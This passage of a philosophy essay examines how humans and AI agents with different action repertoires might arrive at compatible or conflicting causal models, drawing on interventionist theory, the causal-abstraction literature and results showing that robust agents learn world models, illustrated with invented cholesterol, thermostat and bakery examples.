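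Woodward's reply works for the grill but not for cholesterol. Nobody can change total cholesterol while holding LDL and HDL fixed, because the total is their sum, so the definition can't be applied to a model that contains all three. Anyone who wants LDL and HDL in the model has to take the total out. The finer model then replaces the coarse one, and Woodward's reply doesn't cover replacement. An AI that perceived and acted at a finer grain than we do might well replace many of our variables in this way.

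Popa concludes that Woodward's theory isn't fully independent of agents either. Woodward accepts that people's purposes affect which variables they use, and says he isn't looking for the complete description that God would give. But he thinks some variables are better than others, and his work supplies several tests for judging which are better.

- One can set each variable while holding the others fixed.
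- Setting a variable to a given value has the same effect however one does it.
- The relationships between the variables stay stable under intervention, so that people can use them for control.
- The variables cover the possibilities that are worth taking seriously, which Woodward thinks depends largely on how the world works.

Woodward thinks that once someone has stated their broad goals clearly enough, the rest of the choice is objective. It then depends on the system's physical properties and not on any further facts about people's interests.

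Two agents with the same powers can apply these tests and still choose different variables if their goals differ. Take the AI that controls a separate valve for every room of a building. Suppose the rooms are identical and well insulated from each other, it is 0 degrees outside, and people are comfortable between 17 and 23 degrees. If each room loses heat in proportion to its temperature, the building needs the same amount of heat whether every room is at 20 or half are at 10 and half at 30. If the AI's goals concerned only fuel use, it could therefore use the average temperature as a variable. If its goals included comfort, it couldn't, because everyone is comfortable in the first case and nobody is in the second.

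It is harder to say whether an agent's *powers* matter. If "however one does it" covers every possible surgical change, then the average room temperature is a bad variable for predicting comfort, even for a tenant whose only thermostat heats all the rooms equally. The tenant and the AI should then choose the same variables. But hardly any everyday variable would pass this test. Different ways of changing the unemployment rate or the price of food, for example, can have different effects.

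Woodward's wording also allows a weaker test, which covers only the circumstances the model is meant for. Under this test, the tenant can keep the average, but the AI has to give it up. I think this reading is closer to how scientists work, and it does make the right variables depend on what an agent can do.

That doesn't make the causal relations subjective. For the tenant and both AIs alike, it is true that the average temperature determines the fuel bill but doesn't determine comfort if someone can heat the rooms separately. DeWitt (2026) defends a position of this kind in *Pragmatist Realism about Causation*. Pragmatists explain the concept of causation by what people use it for, and some philosophers think they must therefore accept that causation depends on an agent's perspective. DeWitt rejects this inference and holds that our concerns only pick out causes.

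DeWitt also argues that pragmatist realism is compatible with Jenann Ismael's perspectivalism. Ismael's *How Do Causes Depend on Us* (2015) refines Price's thesis into a version she considers more faithful to what his arguments show. If DeWitt is right, perspectivalists and realists disagree partly about emphasis. Under pragmatist realism, an AI with concerns very different from ours could pick out different causes without either of us being wrong about the world.

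### Omar's three attempts

Even if causal relations are objective, two agents may be unable to show each other which ones hold. An impossibility result by Jørgensen and colleagues explains why.

- *Actions*, each of which produces some distribution of measurable low-level features. Doing nothing special counts as one of the actions.
- A *representation*, which computes the variables of interest from those features, as total cholesterol is computed from LDL and HDL.
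- A *causal model* whose variables correspond to the representation.
- An *interpretation*, a rule that says which actions count as which interventions in the model.

A model is valid, under a given interpretation, if every action that counts as an intervention has the results the model predicts. The framework doesn't assume that a causal model generated the data. Within it, a good fit proves little, because some causal model can reproduce all the results so long as every action changes the distribution of the variables, and several models can if there is more than one variable.

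Sofia and Omar had not agreed on an interpretation, and the numbers from their conversation show what went wrong. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, which are jointly normal with a covariance of 1. Sofia is sure that A causes B and asks him to set B to 5. The table shows his measurements before he does anything and after each of his three attempts.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Before any action | mean 0, variance 1 | mean 0, variance 2 |
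| First attempt | mean 2, variance 4 | mean 0, variance 7 |
| Second attempt | always 1 | always 5 |
| Third attempt | mean 0, variance 1 | always 5 |

If A causes B, setting B to 5 should leave A with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If B causes A, setting B to 5 should give A a mean of 2.5 and a variance of ½. Sofia rejects the first attempt to set B to 5 because B isn't 5 and the second because A has changed too, and she accepts the third.

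But someone who thought that B causes A could reject the third attempt in the same way. By their model, A should have changed, so they would conclude that Omar must have interfered with it. Sofia's prediction is now only that if Omar makes B equal 5 without changing the distribution of A, then B will be 5 and A will have its old distribution, which is true whether A causes B or B causes A.

### Why the circle is hard to avoid

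Under any sensible interpretation, an action sets B to 5 only if B ends up at 5. Jørgensen and colleagues list four further properties that one might want an interpretation to have.

- **D1.** If an action has exactly the results that the model predicts for some intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- **D2.** An action never counts as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
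- **D3.** Whether an action counts as a particular intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
- **D4.** If an action creates dependencies between variables that the model's arrows don't allow, it doesn't count as an intervention.

Together, the four properties guarantee that the model can never fail, although each looks harmless on its own. Suppose an action *a* changes the distribution of the variables, and an interpretation with all four properties counts *a* as the intervention *d*. By D4, the results of *a* are compatible with the model's arrows. So some intervention *b* in the model, which may change every variable's rule at once, predicts exactly those results.

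Now add *b* to the interventions under consideration. By D1, *a* counts as *b*. By D3, it still counts as *d*. By D2, the model must then predict the same results for both, so

$$P_{\text{model}}(\cdot\mid d)=P_{\text{model}}(\cdot\mid b)=P_{\text{world}}(\cdot\mid a)$$

*a* could count as *d* only because it did what the model predicts for *d*. The same is true of every such action, so every model that fits the passive observations passes every experimental test.

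Omar's second attempt illustrates the proof. His results perfectly match the intervention *b*, which sets A to 1 and B to 5. Sofia asked for an intervention that sets only B, under which A should keep its usual spread. The attempt can't count as both interventions, so Sofia can say it was never the one she wanted.

### Ways out

To escape the circle, one has to give up at least one of the four properties. Jørgensen and colleagues work through the options.

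Without D1, one can insist that every intervention cuts a variable off completely from its usual causes. When people take the drug that raises LDL alone, the heart-disease score still varies with total cholesterol, so the drug counts as an intervention only on the total. The coarse model fails because it gets the result wrong. Under the circular interpretation, its defenders could have said that the drug also intervened on heart disease.

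Without D2, one action can count as several interventions. An action that changes the rules for A and B counts as an intervention on A, on B and on both together. The model has to be right about all three, which makes its errors even harder to excuse.

Both options are severe, because under either one Omar's first attempt refutes both Sofia's model and the rival model. In that attempt, the mean of A rose to 2 and the mean of B stayed at 0. The attempt counts as an intervention on A, so if A causes B in the way Sofia thinks, the mean of B should also have risen to 2. It also counts as an intervention on B that left B's mean unchanged, so on the rival model the mean of A should have stayed at 0. Most scientists would say instead that Omar had bungled the experiment.

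One can also give up D3 or D4. Without D3, the meaning of an experiment depends on which other interventions the modeller has listed. If one gives up D4, one can test only models that leave out some possible arrow, so tests can't help decide between "A causes B" and "B causes A".

A more natural proposal is to give up both D1 and D2 and count only the *simplest* action that sets a variable in the required way. Suppose researchers pay people to smoke for a week to find out what smoking does to the heart, and the participants take up vigorous exercise to compensate. The study no longer measures the effect of smoking. Smoking and exercising isn't the simplest way to take up smoking, so this proposal would exclude that combination.

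But which model is simpler can depend on how simplicity is measured. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine someone who can walk to any of six positions, three on the left and three on the right. Two of the positions on the left give a reward of +1 and the third gives −1. A coarse model with only two variables, side and reward, predicts that going left gives +1 two-thirds of the time.

If the simplest action is the least specific one, the walker goes left by picking one of the three positions at random, and the model is right. If it is instead the one with the fewest steps, the walker always goes to the nearest position on the left, which gives −1, so the model is wrong.

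A step that is easy for one agent can be hard for another. For a person, heating a whole building evenly is simpler than heating each room to a different temperature, but for an AI with a valve in every room, the two may take the same effort. If each agent counts whatever is simplest for it as an intervention, a human and an AI could use the same interpretation and still disagree about which experiments are fair.

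### When both sides appeal to experiment

Jørgensen and colleagues also construct a case in which the available actions make a causal arrow look reversed. Z1 and Z2 are each either 0 or 1, and in the model that generates the data, Z1 causes Z2. Z1 is 1 half the time. Z2 is 1 in 60% of cases when Z1 is 1 and in 40% when Z1 is 0.

An agent has only four actions. One sets Z2 to 1 and also makes Z1 equal 1 in 60% of cases. Another sets Z2 to 0 and makes Z1 equal 1 in 40% of cases. The other two set Z1 to 1 or to 0, and both make Z2 equal 1 in 50% of cases. If the agent thinks of each action as setting a single variable, it will find that setting Z2 changes how often Z1 equals 1, but that Z2 equals 1 half the time however it sets Z1. It will conclude that Z2 causes Z1, and none of its experiments will contradict that conclusion.

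Woodward would say that the agent is mistaken, because its way of setting Z2 also affects Z1 by another route, so the change isn't surgical. This is a good answer, but giving it requires knowing how the action works. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward argues that needing such knowledge doesn't make his theory viciously circular. To test whether X causes Y, an experimenter has to know other causal facts, such as whether her action affects Y directly, but she doesn't need to know already whether X causes Y.

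An AI and a human might agree on few such facts, especially if the AI's actions are too fast or intricate for anyone to follow. The problem also arises when people experiment on AI. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of making a language model more honest. Developers could do this by training it on human feedback or on written principles, and people have no shared intuition about whether these are the same intervention or two different ones.

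If a human and an AI each claim that experiments support their causal model, both may be reporting their results accurately. A failed prediction alone doesn't show whether the model is wrong or the agent misjudged which intervention its action carried out. A successful prediction is weak evidence if the agent decided afterwards which trials to count. Each side should have to say beforehand which actions count as which interventions, for reasons that don't depend on the results.

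They could also ignore the arrows in their causal models and compare what each expects to happen after a particular action, such as opening one valve or giving one drug. They can check these predictions without classifying the action as an intervention. But if nobody has tried the action, an agent that relies on its causal model to predict the result must again decide which intervention the action would be.

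## The view that both models can describe one world

When a human and an AI disagree about causes, perhaps neither is wrong. Perspectival realists would expect this, since they think people with different senses, instruments and theories can all have knowledge of one world. But two models can also contradict each other, so perspectival realists need a way to distinguish partial descriptions of the same thing from incompatible ones.

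### Colours and atomic nuclei

The philosopher Ronald Giere compared science with colour vision in his 2006 book *Scientific Perspectivism*. Most people have three kinds of colour-sensitive cell in their eyes. Dogs and some colour-blind people have two, so some surfaces that look red and green to most of us look alike to them. Giere thinks neither kind of viewer is mistaken, because colours come from the interaction between surfaces and the viewer's visual system. He thinks instruments and theories work similarly. An infrared telescope and an ordinary one produce different images of the same galaxy, and both images can be accurate.

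Menzies and Price also compared causation with colour, but they wanted to explain what "cause" means, while Giere wants to explain how knowledge can be both limited and real. Even people with ordinary eyesight miss some differences. Two paints can reflect different mixtures of wavelengths and still look identical, because each of the three kinds of cell responds equally to both. Similarly, a doctor who measures only total cholesterol can get the total right but miss an important difference, because she can't distinguish a patient with 150 units of LDL and 50 of HDL from a patient with 100 of each.

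Michela Massimi, in her 2022 book *Perspectival Realism*, asks how people with such limited standpoints can jointly support claims about one world. Part of her answer is that people can use one standpoint to test claims made from another. For example, thermometers, ice cores and tree rings have different weaknesses, so their agreement is stronger evidence that the planet is warming than any one of them alone. She thinks models help because they let people with different expertise draw conclusions that none of them could have drawn alone.

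It is harder to see how two models can both describe one world when they conflict. Margaret Morrison raised this problem in a 2011 article, *One Phenomenon, Many Models*, using models of the atomic nucleus. The liquid-drop model treats the nucleus as a drop of fluid whose particles interact strongly with their neighbours, and it helps explain nuclear fission. In the shell model, the particles move almost independently of each other, which helps explain why certain numbers of protons or neutrons make a nucleus unusually stable. Physicists use both models. Morrison objects that if we call each one true from its own perspective, we still haven't learned what a nucleus is like.

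Anjan Chakravartty doubts that realists need perspectives. In a 2010 article, *Perspectivism, Inconsistent Models, and Contrastive Explanation*, he argues that facts said to depend on a perspective are often ordinary facts about how a thing behaves in different circumstances. A nucleus might behave like a liquid drop in some processes and like a set of shells in others, and both statements would be true from every perspective.

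Massimi replies that these objections are based on seeing a model as a picture whose parts have to match the parts of the real thing. She thinks scientists often use models to explore what is possible, so they can work with two conflicting models without believing both.

That is a reasonable account of physicists who were still working out what a nucleus is, but it is less convincing for a causal model that someone is about to act on. If one model predicts that a dose of a drug will prevent a heart attack and another predicts that the same dose will cause one, calling both models exploratory doesn't help. Chakravartty's approach works better here. It can be true for everybody that raising total cholesterol with one drug increases the risk of heart disease and that raising it with another reduces the risk. Perspectivism then becomes a claim about which of these facts an agent can discover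 and use.

### How concepts depend on the people who use them

Ismael distinguishes several ways in which a concept can depend on its users. Words like "here" and "now" refer to different places or times depending on who says them. Words like "foreigner" and "nearby" are relative to something the speaker leaves out, so "nearby" means near to some unstated person or thing. Ismael calls this implicit relativisation.

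The remaining kind, pragmatic dependence, is less obvious. The concept picks out something we could describe without mentioning people, but facts about people explain why they have a concept for that thing rather than for one of the many alternatives. Although she says we can't understand corkscrews without knowing the practical setting in which people use them, a claim about how a corkscrew is built isn't about people.

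Price's comparison between "cause" and "foreigner" suggests that "cause" has an unstated place for the speaker's viewpoint, but Ismael thinks the dependence on viewpoint is pragmatic. Anyone who can use "foreigner" competently knows that it applies to different people once you cross a border, while competent users of "cause" have no idea that the direction of causation might depend on their viewpoint. She asked students and friends how they would describe Price's creatures who live backwards in time. Most had no strong intuitions, and the rest disagreed. She concludes that ordinary usage doesn't cover the case, because nobody has ever needed it to.

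She prefers a comparison with simultaneity. Physicists discovered that whether two distant events happen at the same time depends on a frame of reference, in this case a state of motion. That was a discovery about the world, not about the meaning of "simultaneous". A similar account of causation has to identify an *invariant* structure, which is the same for everybody, and a frame that one adds to it to recover the familiar concept. It also has to be able to describe the frame in objective terms.

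Drawing on Pearl's work, Ismael identifies the invariant part as the way variables depend on each other, and the frame as a choice of which variables to treat as set from outside the model. If we choose the earlier variables, causes come before effects. The mathematics also allows us to choose the later ones, but the answers would be much less useful to creatures like us.

Ismael was writing about the direction of time, but an agent's action repertoire can also serve as a frame. One example is the claim that each extra unit of total cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease by a certain amount. How the risk depends on LDL and HDL is the same in every frame. If we add a list of the ways an agent can change them, we may be able to recover a single effect for the total. Similarly, Ruth and Karl get opposite arrows from the same four voltages because they have different sets of knobs. In each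 case we can describe the repertoire objectively, by saying which quantities each action changes.

This makes dependence on a repertoire pragmatic in Ismael's sense, but it is easier to notice than dependence on a direction in time. She compares frames to lenses. People who can swap lenses can see what stays the same, but if everyone wears rose-coloured glasses, they will take it as common sense that the world is red. Doctors can swap repertoires by trying each other's drugs, whereas nobody can swap directions in time by borrowing the memories of a creature that lives backwards.

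The word "cause" could also come to have a hidden blank for a repertoire of actions. Ismael argues against a blank in "cause" on the grounds that nobody has any use for one, but many of the people she spoke to agreed that we would start using one if we had to talk to creatures with a reversed sense of time. People who work with an AI may need to do something similar. Doctors who all use the same diet can say "raising total cholesterol raises the risk" and be understood, but they might have to add "by diet" when they talk to a machine that can alter LDL and HDL separately.

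How much these agents would have in common depends on how much remains after removing both frames. Ismael thinks this varies a great deal from case to case. Removing a spatial viewpoint still leaves a rich set of facts about where things are relative to each other, but removing human practices leaves very little of the value of a dollar or the beauty of a rainbow. She places causation somewhere between these cases.

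### When a coarse model fits a fine one

The theory of causal abstraction offers a more exact test of whether two causal models are consistent. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) sets out the basic version, which has a fine-grained model with variables X, a coarse-grained model with variables Y, and two maps between them.

- The *state map*, τ, turns each state of the fine model into a state of the coarse one. For example, it might add LDL and HDL to give total cholesterol.
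- The *intervention map*, ω, turns each fine intervention in a stated set I into a coarse intervention.

The coarse model is an *exact transformation* of the fine one if, for every intervention i in the set I,

$$\tau\big(P_X^{\mathrm{do}(i)}\big)=P_Y^{\mathrm{do}(\omega(i))}$$

This equation expresses interventional consistency. On the left, we intervene in the fine model and then summarise the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and carry it out in the coarse model. Intervening and summarising *commute* when both sides give the same probabilities.

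Rubenstein and colleagues add two requirements for ω. Every coarse intervention must correspond to at least one fine intervention, so that the coarse model includes only changes that can be brought about. ω must also preserve order, which means that if one fine intervention is another with a step added, the same must be true of the coarse interventions they map to.

One of their examples shows why order matters. X1 is always 1, X2 varies, and the coarse variable is their sum. Fixing X2 at 0 makes the sum 1, and then fixing X1 at 0 as well makes it 0. A coarse model can predict both results correctly, but in that model the second step undoes the first, because the sum can't be fixed at both 1 and 0, whereas in the fine model the two steps don't conflict.

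The test covers only the interventions in I, so changing what an agent can do can change whether an abstraction passes. Rubenstein and colleagues stress that none of the abstractions they prove exact would stay exact if they allowed larger sets of fine interventions.

One of these abstractions replaces many variables with averages. Suppose a building has two radiators and two rooms. Turning the first radiator up by one unit warms the rooms by 0.7 and 0.3 degrees, and turning the second up by one unit warms them by 0.2 and 0.8 degrees. One unit from either radiator adds one degree in total across the two rooms, so the average temperature depends only on the average radiator setting. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that averages can replace the individual variables if every cause has the same total effect and the agent sets all the causes together, all the effects together, or both.

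Now suppose the agent can fix the first radiator while the second keeps fluctuating. This doesn't fix the average setting at any value, so it doesn't match any intervention in the coarse model, and the abstraction is no longer exact. The mismatch is small, because the average temperature still follows the average setting. Adding interventions that shift the average without fixing it could repair the model.

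Gaining an ability can also complete an abstraction. If the coarse model includes an intervention that sets both radiators to the same value, but nobody can yet control them, that intervention has no match at the fine level until someone installs a thermostat.

Two models can even have differently shaped graphs and still be exactly consistent. Suppose each of two bakeries charges £1 for a loaf plus half of what the other charged the day before. Both prices settle at £2. A daily model has an arrow from each bakery's price on one day to the other's price on the next, so it contains no loops. A monthly model includes only the prices the bakeries settle on, with an arrow in each direction between them, forming a loop. If the first bakery holds its price at £4, both models predict that the second will charge £3.

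Rubenstein and colleagues prove that this works for a whole class of systems that settle down, as long as each intervention holds a variable constant for all time. If the first bakery charges £4 for only one day, the second charges £3 the next day, the first charges £2.50 the day after, and the prices gradually return to £2. The monthly model has no intervention that corresponds to this one-day change. An agent that can change prices for a day needs the daily model, but the monthly model is just as correct for an agent that can only set them permanently.

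### Cholesterol again

Total cholesterol is a real example of this problem. Rubenstein and colleagues recount that researchers used various diets to test how it affected heart disease. Some found that raising total cholesterol increased heart disease, while others found that it reduced it. The results conflicted because the diets had changed LDL and HDL in different proportions.

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, study the problem with a hypothetical example. LDL and HDL can each be high or low, and total cholesterol is "medium" when exactly one of them is high. If someone sets the total to medium by making HDL high and LDL low, the probability of heart disease is 10%. If they make LDL high and HDL low, it is 80%. The probability across the whole population is about 48%, so setting the total to medium could greatly lower or greatly raise the risk, depending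 on which one is high.

Observation doesn't help much. In Spirtes and Scheines's figures, about 61% of people who naturally have medium total cholesterol get heart disease, but this is an average of two groups and doesn't match the rate in either. A randomised trial could also mislead people, since it would measure the effect of whichever method the researchers used to change total cholesterol, and the results wouldn't show that the method mattered. Spirtes and Scheines suggest that researchers could report both possible effects, assign probabilities to the different methods, or admit that they can't tell.

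The ambiguity also depends on which outcome one is predicting. In a variation on the example, a medium total gives a 30% chance of heart disease however one brings it about. But HDL also causes another disease, which affects 20% of people with low HDL and 90% of those with high HDL. Total cholesterol would then predict heart disease well but the other disease badly.

The effect depends on the repertoire too, as with the balanced diet and the LDL drug. Some new invented coefficients show how widely it can vary. Suppose that each extra unit of LDL raises a person's risk of heart disease by 0.02 and each extra unit of HDL lowers it by 0.01. If LDL makes up a share s of a rise in total cholesterol, each unit of the rise changes the risk by

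$$0.02s-0.01(1-s)=0.03s-0.01$$

A doctor whose only drug raises LDL and HDL in the ratio 2:1 will find that each unit increase in total cholesterol raises risk by 0.01, which is correct for every dose. An agent that can change LDL and HDL separately will find no single effect. The effect per unit is 0.02 if the agent raises only LDL, −0.01 if it raises only HDL, and zero if it raises both and LDL makes up a third of the rise. The effect can also fall outside this range. If the agent raises LDL by 10 units and lowers HDL by 9, total cholesterol rises by one unit and risk rises by 0.29.

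The finer agent can still explain why the doctor's number works for her drug, but the doctor can't use that number to predict what the finer agent's actions will do.

A model can sometimes keep a coarse variable if it includes extra information. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) considers insurance companies whose plans affect whether they approve a claim. An analyst combines two plans into one category, "cheap". To add some numbers, suppose one cheap plan leads to approval 90% of the time and the other 10%. If customers choose the two equally often, choosing a cheap plan gives a 50% chance of approval. But if one company sells the better plan to 80% of its customers who choose a cheap plan, the chance for those customers is 74%.

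The company affects approval only through the plan. But an analyst who has merged the plans needs to know the company to predict approval well, so the coarse model may need an extra arrow from company to approval. A person and an AI could therefore disagree about whether that arrow exists simply because only the AI distinguishes the plans.

### Stricter tests

Exact transformations allow some odd cases. Suppose a machine tosses a hidden coin, then gives B the same value as A on heads and the opposite value on tails. If the coin is fair, B is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever anyone does to A. A model with no arrow from A to B therefore passes the test for an exact transformation, although the machine uses A every time. If the coin instead lands heads 90% of the time, B will match A 90% of the time and the model will fail.

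In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern show that two unrelated models can each be an exact transformation of the other. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) discusses a coarse model that remains exact after one of its causal links is deleted, and under state maps that only swap equally likely values.

Beckers and Halpern respond with a series of stricter definitions. In a *uniform* transformation, the coarse model must be able to match the fine one whatever the probabilities of the background conditions. This rules out the model with no arrow from A to B, because that model works only for a fair coin. The requirement is sensible when an AI might be able to bias the coin.

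They also define a *τ-abstraction*, in which the state map determines which coarse intervention corresponds to each fine one, so the modeller can no longer choose whichever pairing makes the models agree. A *strong* abstraction must also cover every intervention that one can make in the coarse model.

In a *constructive* abstraction, each coarse variable summarises its own separate group of fine variables, as total cholesterol summarises LDL and HDL. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, under some minor technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025), which uses a more general mathematical framework, gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive. If that framework is the right one for comparing minds, a human's variables could be a strong abstraction of an AI's without each one summarising a separate group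 of the AI's variables.

The usual definitions of abstraction compare the results two models give for a list of questions, such as what would happen if someone set a certain variable. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) propose also checking whether each mechanism in the coarse model corresponds to some arrangement of mechanisms in the fine one. Two models could give the same results for every listed question and still fail this test. It is not yet known how often familiar examples of abstraction pass it.

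None of these tests guarantees that the coarse model is right about the world. Jørgensen and colleagues construct a case in which a fine model correctly predicts the results of the available actions, but a τ-abstraction of it does not. They also give a transformation that preserves correct predictions but doesn't qualify as a τ-abstraction.

Abstraction relates interventions in one model to interventions in another, but interventions are not actions. We might explain what a coarse intervention is by pointing to the fine interventions that match it. We would then have to explain those, perhaps with a still finer model, and so on. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that we can stop this regress only by saying which actions count as which interventions. This means that even if a human and an AI can show how their models fit together, they also have to agree about what each of them is doing when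 it acts.

### Models that nearly fit

Few useful summaries are exact in practice, so Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Halpern extended the theory in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) to coarse models that only approximate the underlying system. They compare the two models' predictions for each intervention and combine the differences into an overall error.

The cholesterol model shows how much depends on how one combines them. The table uses the same invented coefficients as before and compares the actual change in risk with the coarse model's prediction of 0.01 per unit of total cholesterol.

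| Action | Change in total | Actual change in risk | Predicted change in risk | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise LDL by 2 and HDL by 1 | +3 | +0.03 | +0.03 | 0 |
| Raise LDL by 3 | +3 | +0.06 | +0.03 | 0.03 |
| Raise HDL by 3 | +3 | −0.03 | +0.03 | 0.06 |
| Raise LDL by 3 and lower HDL by 3 | 0 | +0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

Suppose a doctor uses the combined drug 98% of the time, raises only LDL 1% of the time, and raises only HDL 1% of the time. Her average error is 0.0009, which she could easily ignore. With the same coarse model and the same patients, an AI that used all four actions equally often would have an average error of 0.045, fifty times as large.

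A model can also be judged by its worst error instead of its average error. The doctor's worst error is 0.06 and the AI's is 0.09, so by this standard even the doctor has a bad model. Researchers have used both methods, and *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, in a version from January 2026, combines them. It averages over interventions, using weights the modeller supplies, but takes the worst case over a range of background conditions similar to those in the data. A model therefore has to work in more than one environment, but not in all of them.

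In the paper's experiments, abstractions learned this way were more robust than those from existing methods to changes in the environment and to errors in the map between interventions. That robustness helps less if the agent changes, because the method starts with a fixed set of interventions that someone considers meaningful or feasible. Weights based on what people usually do are a poor guide to a machine that can do other things and has its own reasons for choosing among them.

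### Passing causal knowledge through a backbone

In the cases so far, one model has always been finer than the other. But an AI's model might be finer than ours in some places and coarser in others, or might use variables that don't correspond to ours. *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge* (D'Acunto and Battiloro, 2025) offers a framework for this situation.

Each agent has its own causal model, and its *causal knowledge* consists of the probabilities that the model gives for passive observation and for every possible intervention. Agents here include sensors and a bank's trading book. Two agents can communicate if their models have a common abstraction that is interventionally consistent with both. D'Acunto and Battiloro call this shared coarser model the *backbone*.

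In the toy example, one agent's model is a chain of three variables, X → Z → Y, and the other's is a chain of four, P → W → T → L. The backbone has two variables, U → M. To pass on what it knows, the first agent summarises its probabilities in terms of U and M. The second agent then translates that summary into its own four variables, which gives the first agent's knowledge from the second agent's perspective.

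Some of the knowledge is lost in passing between the models. Suppose a doctor distinguishes chest pain from heart attacks, while an AI tracks the flow of blood through individual arteries. Their backbone contains only whether a patient takes a certain drug and whether the patient develops heart trouble. The AI predicts that 10% of the patients who take the drug will develop heart trouble, and its detailed predictions imply that almost all of these will have heart attacks, but the doctor receives only the 10% figure.

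The framework requires the doctor's translation to agree with that figure, but it doesn't determine how she divides it. If she usually sees four cases of chest pain for every heart attack, she may expect 8% of the patients to have chest pain and 2% to have heart attacks. She would then badly underestimate the danger, even though the two agents agreed perfectly on the backbone.

Messages can lose even more information when they pass through several agents. D'Acunto and Battiloro give an example with three agents, A, B and C. B has five variables and uses the first three to communicate with A and the last three to communicate with C. Only the middle variable is used for both, so anything C learns about A through B has to pass through that variable. What C learns can also depend on the route, because another intermediary would filter the message differently.

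D'Acunto and Battiloro call the whole set of predictions a *global section* when neighbouring agents' predictions match on every backbone in the network. The term comes from sheaf theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how to fit local pieces of information together. D'Acunto and Battiloro think causal facts about the whole system emerge only from such agreement.

D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa (2026), in *Networks of Causal Abstractions*, extend the idea and work out when repeated exchanges will lead agents to agree. They also built a simple trading system with five agents, using real data on the returns of industry portfolios. Their algorithm recovered the network of abstractions with high precision from the agents' matching predictions. But the researchers had constructed the network themselves, so they knew there were abstractions to find. The test doesn't show whether a human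 and an independently trained AI would have a useful backbone.

Sharing some backbone is a weak condition, since even Ruth and Karl could share one that contained a single dial and no arrows. They would do better with a shared, finer model of the four voltages, which each could use to work out the results of the other's actions. A backbone is most useful when nobody has such a model or when one of the agents couldn't understand it.

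### Whether there is one true model

D'Acunto and Battiloro think that agents have different causal models and that it is a mistake to ask for the unique "true" causal description of a system, because causality itself is relative. They say this is not relativism and compare it to physics, where some quantities depend on the frame of reference and others are the same in every frame.

One of their arguments is that any method of communicating causal knowledge needs the sort of translation their framework describes. Even if an agent could send all of its causal knowledge to another agent, the receiver would still have to translate the message into its own variables. If the agents already share the same variables and model, the translation changes nothing.

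This is a good argument for studying translation, but it doesn't show that there is no true model. They say the framework still works when all the agents have the same model, so it would work if there were one true model and everybody knew it. The fact that it works therefore can't be evidence against a true model.

Their example of a falling share price has a similar weakness. Analysts blame market sentiment, managers blame a poor earnings report, large investors worry about regulation and small investors point to social media. D'Acunto and Battiloro may be right that no single story fully explains the fall, but one larger model could include all four causes. Each group has noticed part of what happened, which explains their disagreement without assuming that each has a different truth.

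D'Acunto and Battiloro also picture the agents as satellites that orbit a planet and see it from different angles. A critic could object that the planet has a definite shape, whatever each satellite sees. D'Acunto and Battiloro could accept that the planet exists and still deny that it corresponds to exactly one causal model.

That weaker claim is much easier to defend. Rubenstein and colleagues also say that there is no such thing as a "correct" model, and their theorems show how several models of one system can be equally accurate for the interventions they cover. In the bakery example, the daily chain and the monthly loop are each right about their own variables, and we can explain exactly how they are related, so there is no point in asking which is the true graph.

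But it doesn't follow that the result of an action depends on who describes it. If the AI and the doctor have the same information about a patient who takes a particular dose, and one gives her a 10% chance of a heart attack while the other gives her an 80% chance, they can't both be right. The theory of abstraction relies on this too, because a test of interventional consistency would be pointless if two models could make conflicting predictions about the same intervention and both be correct.

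A human and an AI can have different variables and different arrows without either being mistaken, provided that each model gets the results of its own stated actions right and the models don't conflict where they overlap. Either could still be ignorant of a lot, because the definition of a backbone doesn't require it to include heart attacks or anything else that people care about.

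## The view that capable agents end up with the same model

People and AIs might come to share a model even if no one designs the AIs to share ours. If an agent reliably gets what it wants, it is presumably right about what its actions do, and two agents who are both right can't contradict each other. Most things may also have only a few good summaries, so careful observers would end up with the same ones. Theorems now support both ideas, but they depend on assumptions about what the agents can do and see.

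### What success requires

The argument from competence starts with a proof in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) that an agent must have learned a causal model of the process behind its data if it keeps making good decisions through a wide enough range of changes in its surroundings. This holds regardless of how the agent is designed or how it learned.

A farmer might cover her hay whenever the barometer reads low. This rule works until a child starts pushing the needle. If she still makes good decisions then, and also when the barometer breaks or the climate shifts, she must be treating the reading as a sign of low pressure rather than a cause of storms.

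The theorem concerns interventions that an agent has to cope with, whoever makes them. The farmer didn't push the needle herself, and an agent that can act in different ways could learn the same causal model from the same meddling child. But both agents have to cope with changes in the same variables. A doctor whose patients only ever change LDL and HDL together can cope with every case she sees and still believe that total cholesterol has a single effect.

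*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that must pursue many goals in a single environment. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its rules never change. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′.

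The simplest goal is to bring about some state, either at the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues combine such goals into ordered sequences, and call the number of goals in a sequence its depth, n. They also join goals with "or". For instance, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine, or find an engineer and report the fault. If the robot is good at its job, the option it chooses is probably the one it is more likely to achieve.

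A series of these choices can reveal a probability. Suppose a robot tries to pick up a wet glass, which works 70% of the time. Before making 50 tries, it must commit to a goal of either at most k successes or more than k. If k is 20, it should choose "more than 20", and if k is 45, it should choose "at most 45". A robot that chooses well will switch to "at most" when k reaches 35, which is 70% of 50. Anyone who watches it choose can work out how likely the glass is to slip, without looking inside the robot or seeing it touch a glass.

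The theorem also covers agents that choose less well. Suppose that for every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Writing P for the true probability and P̂ for the one extracted from the agent's choices, Richens and colleagues prove that

$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

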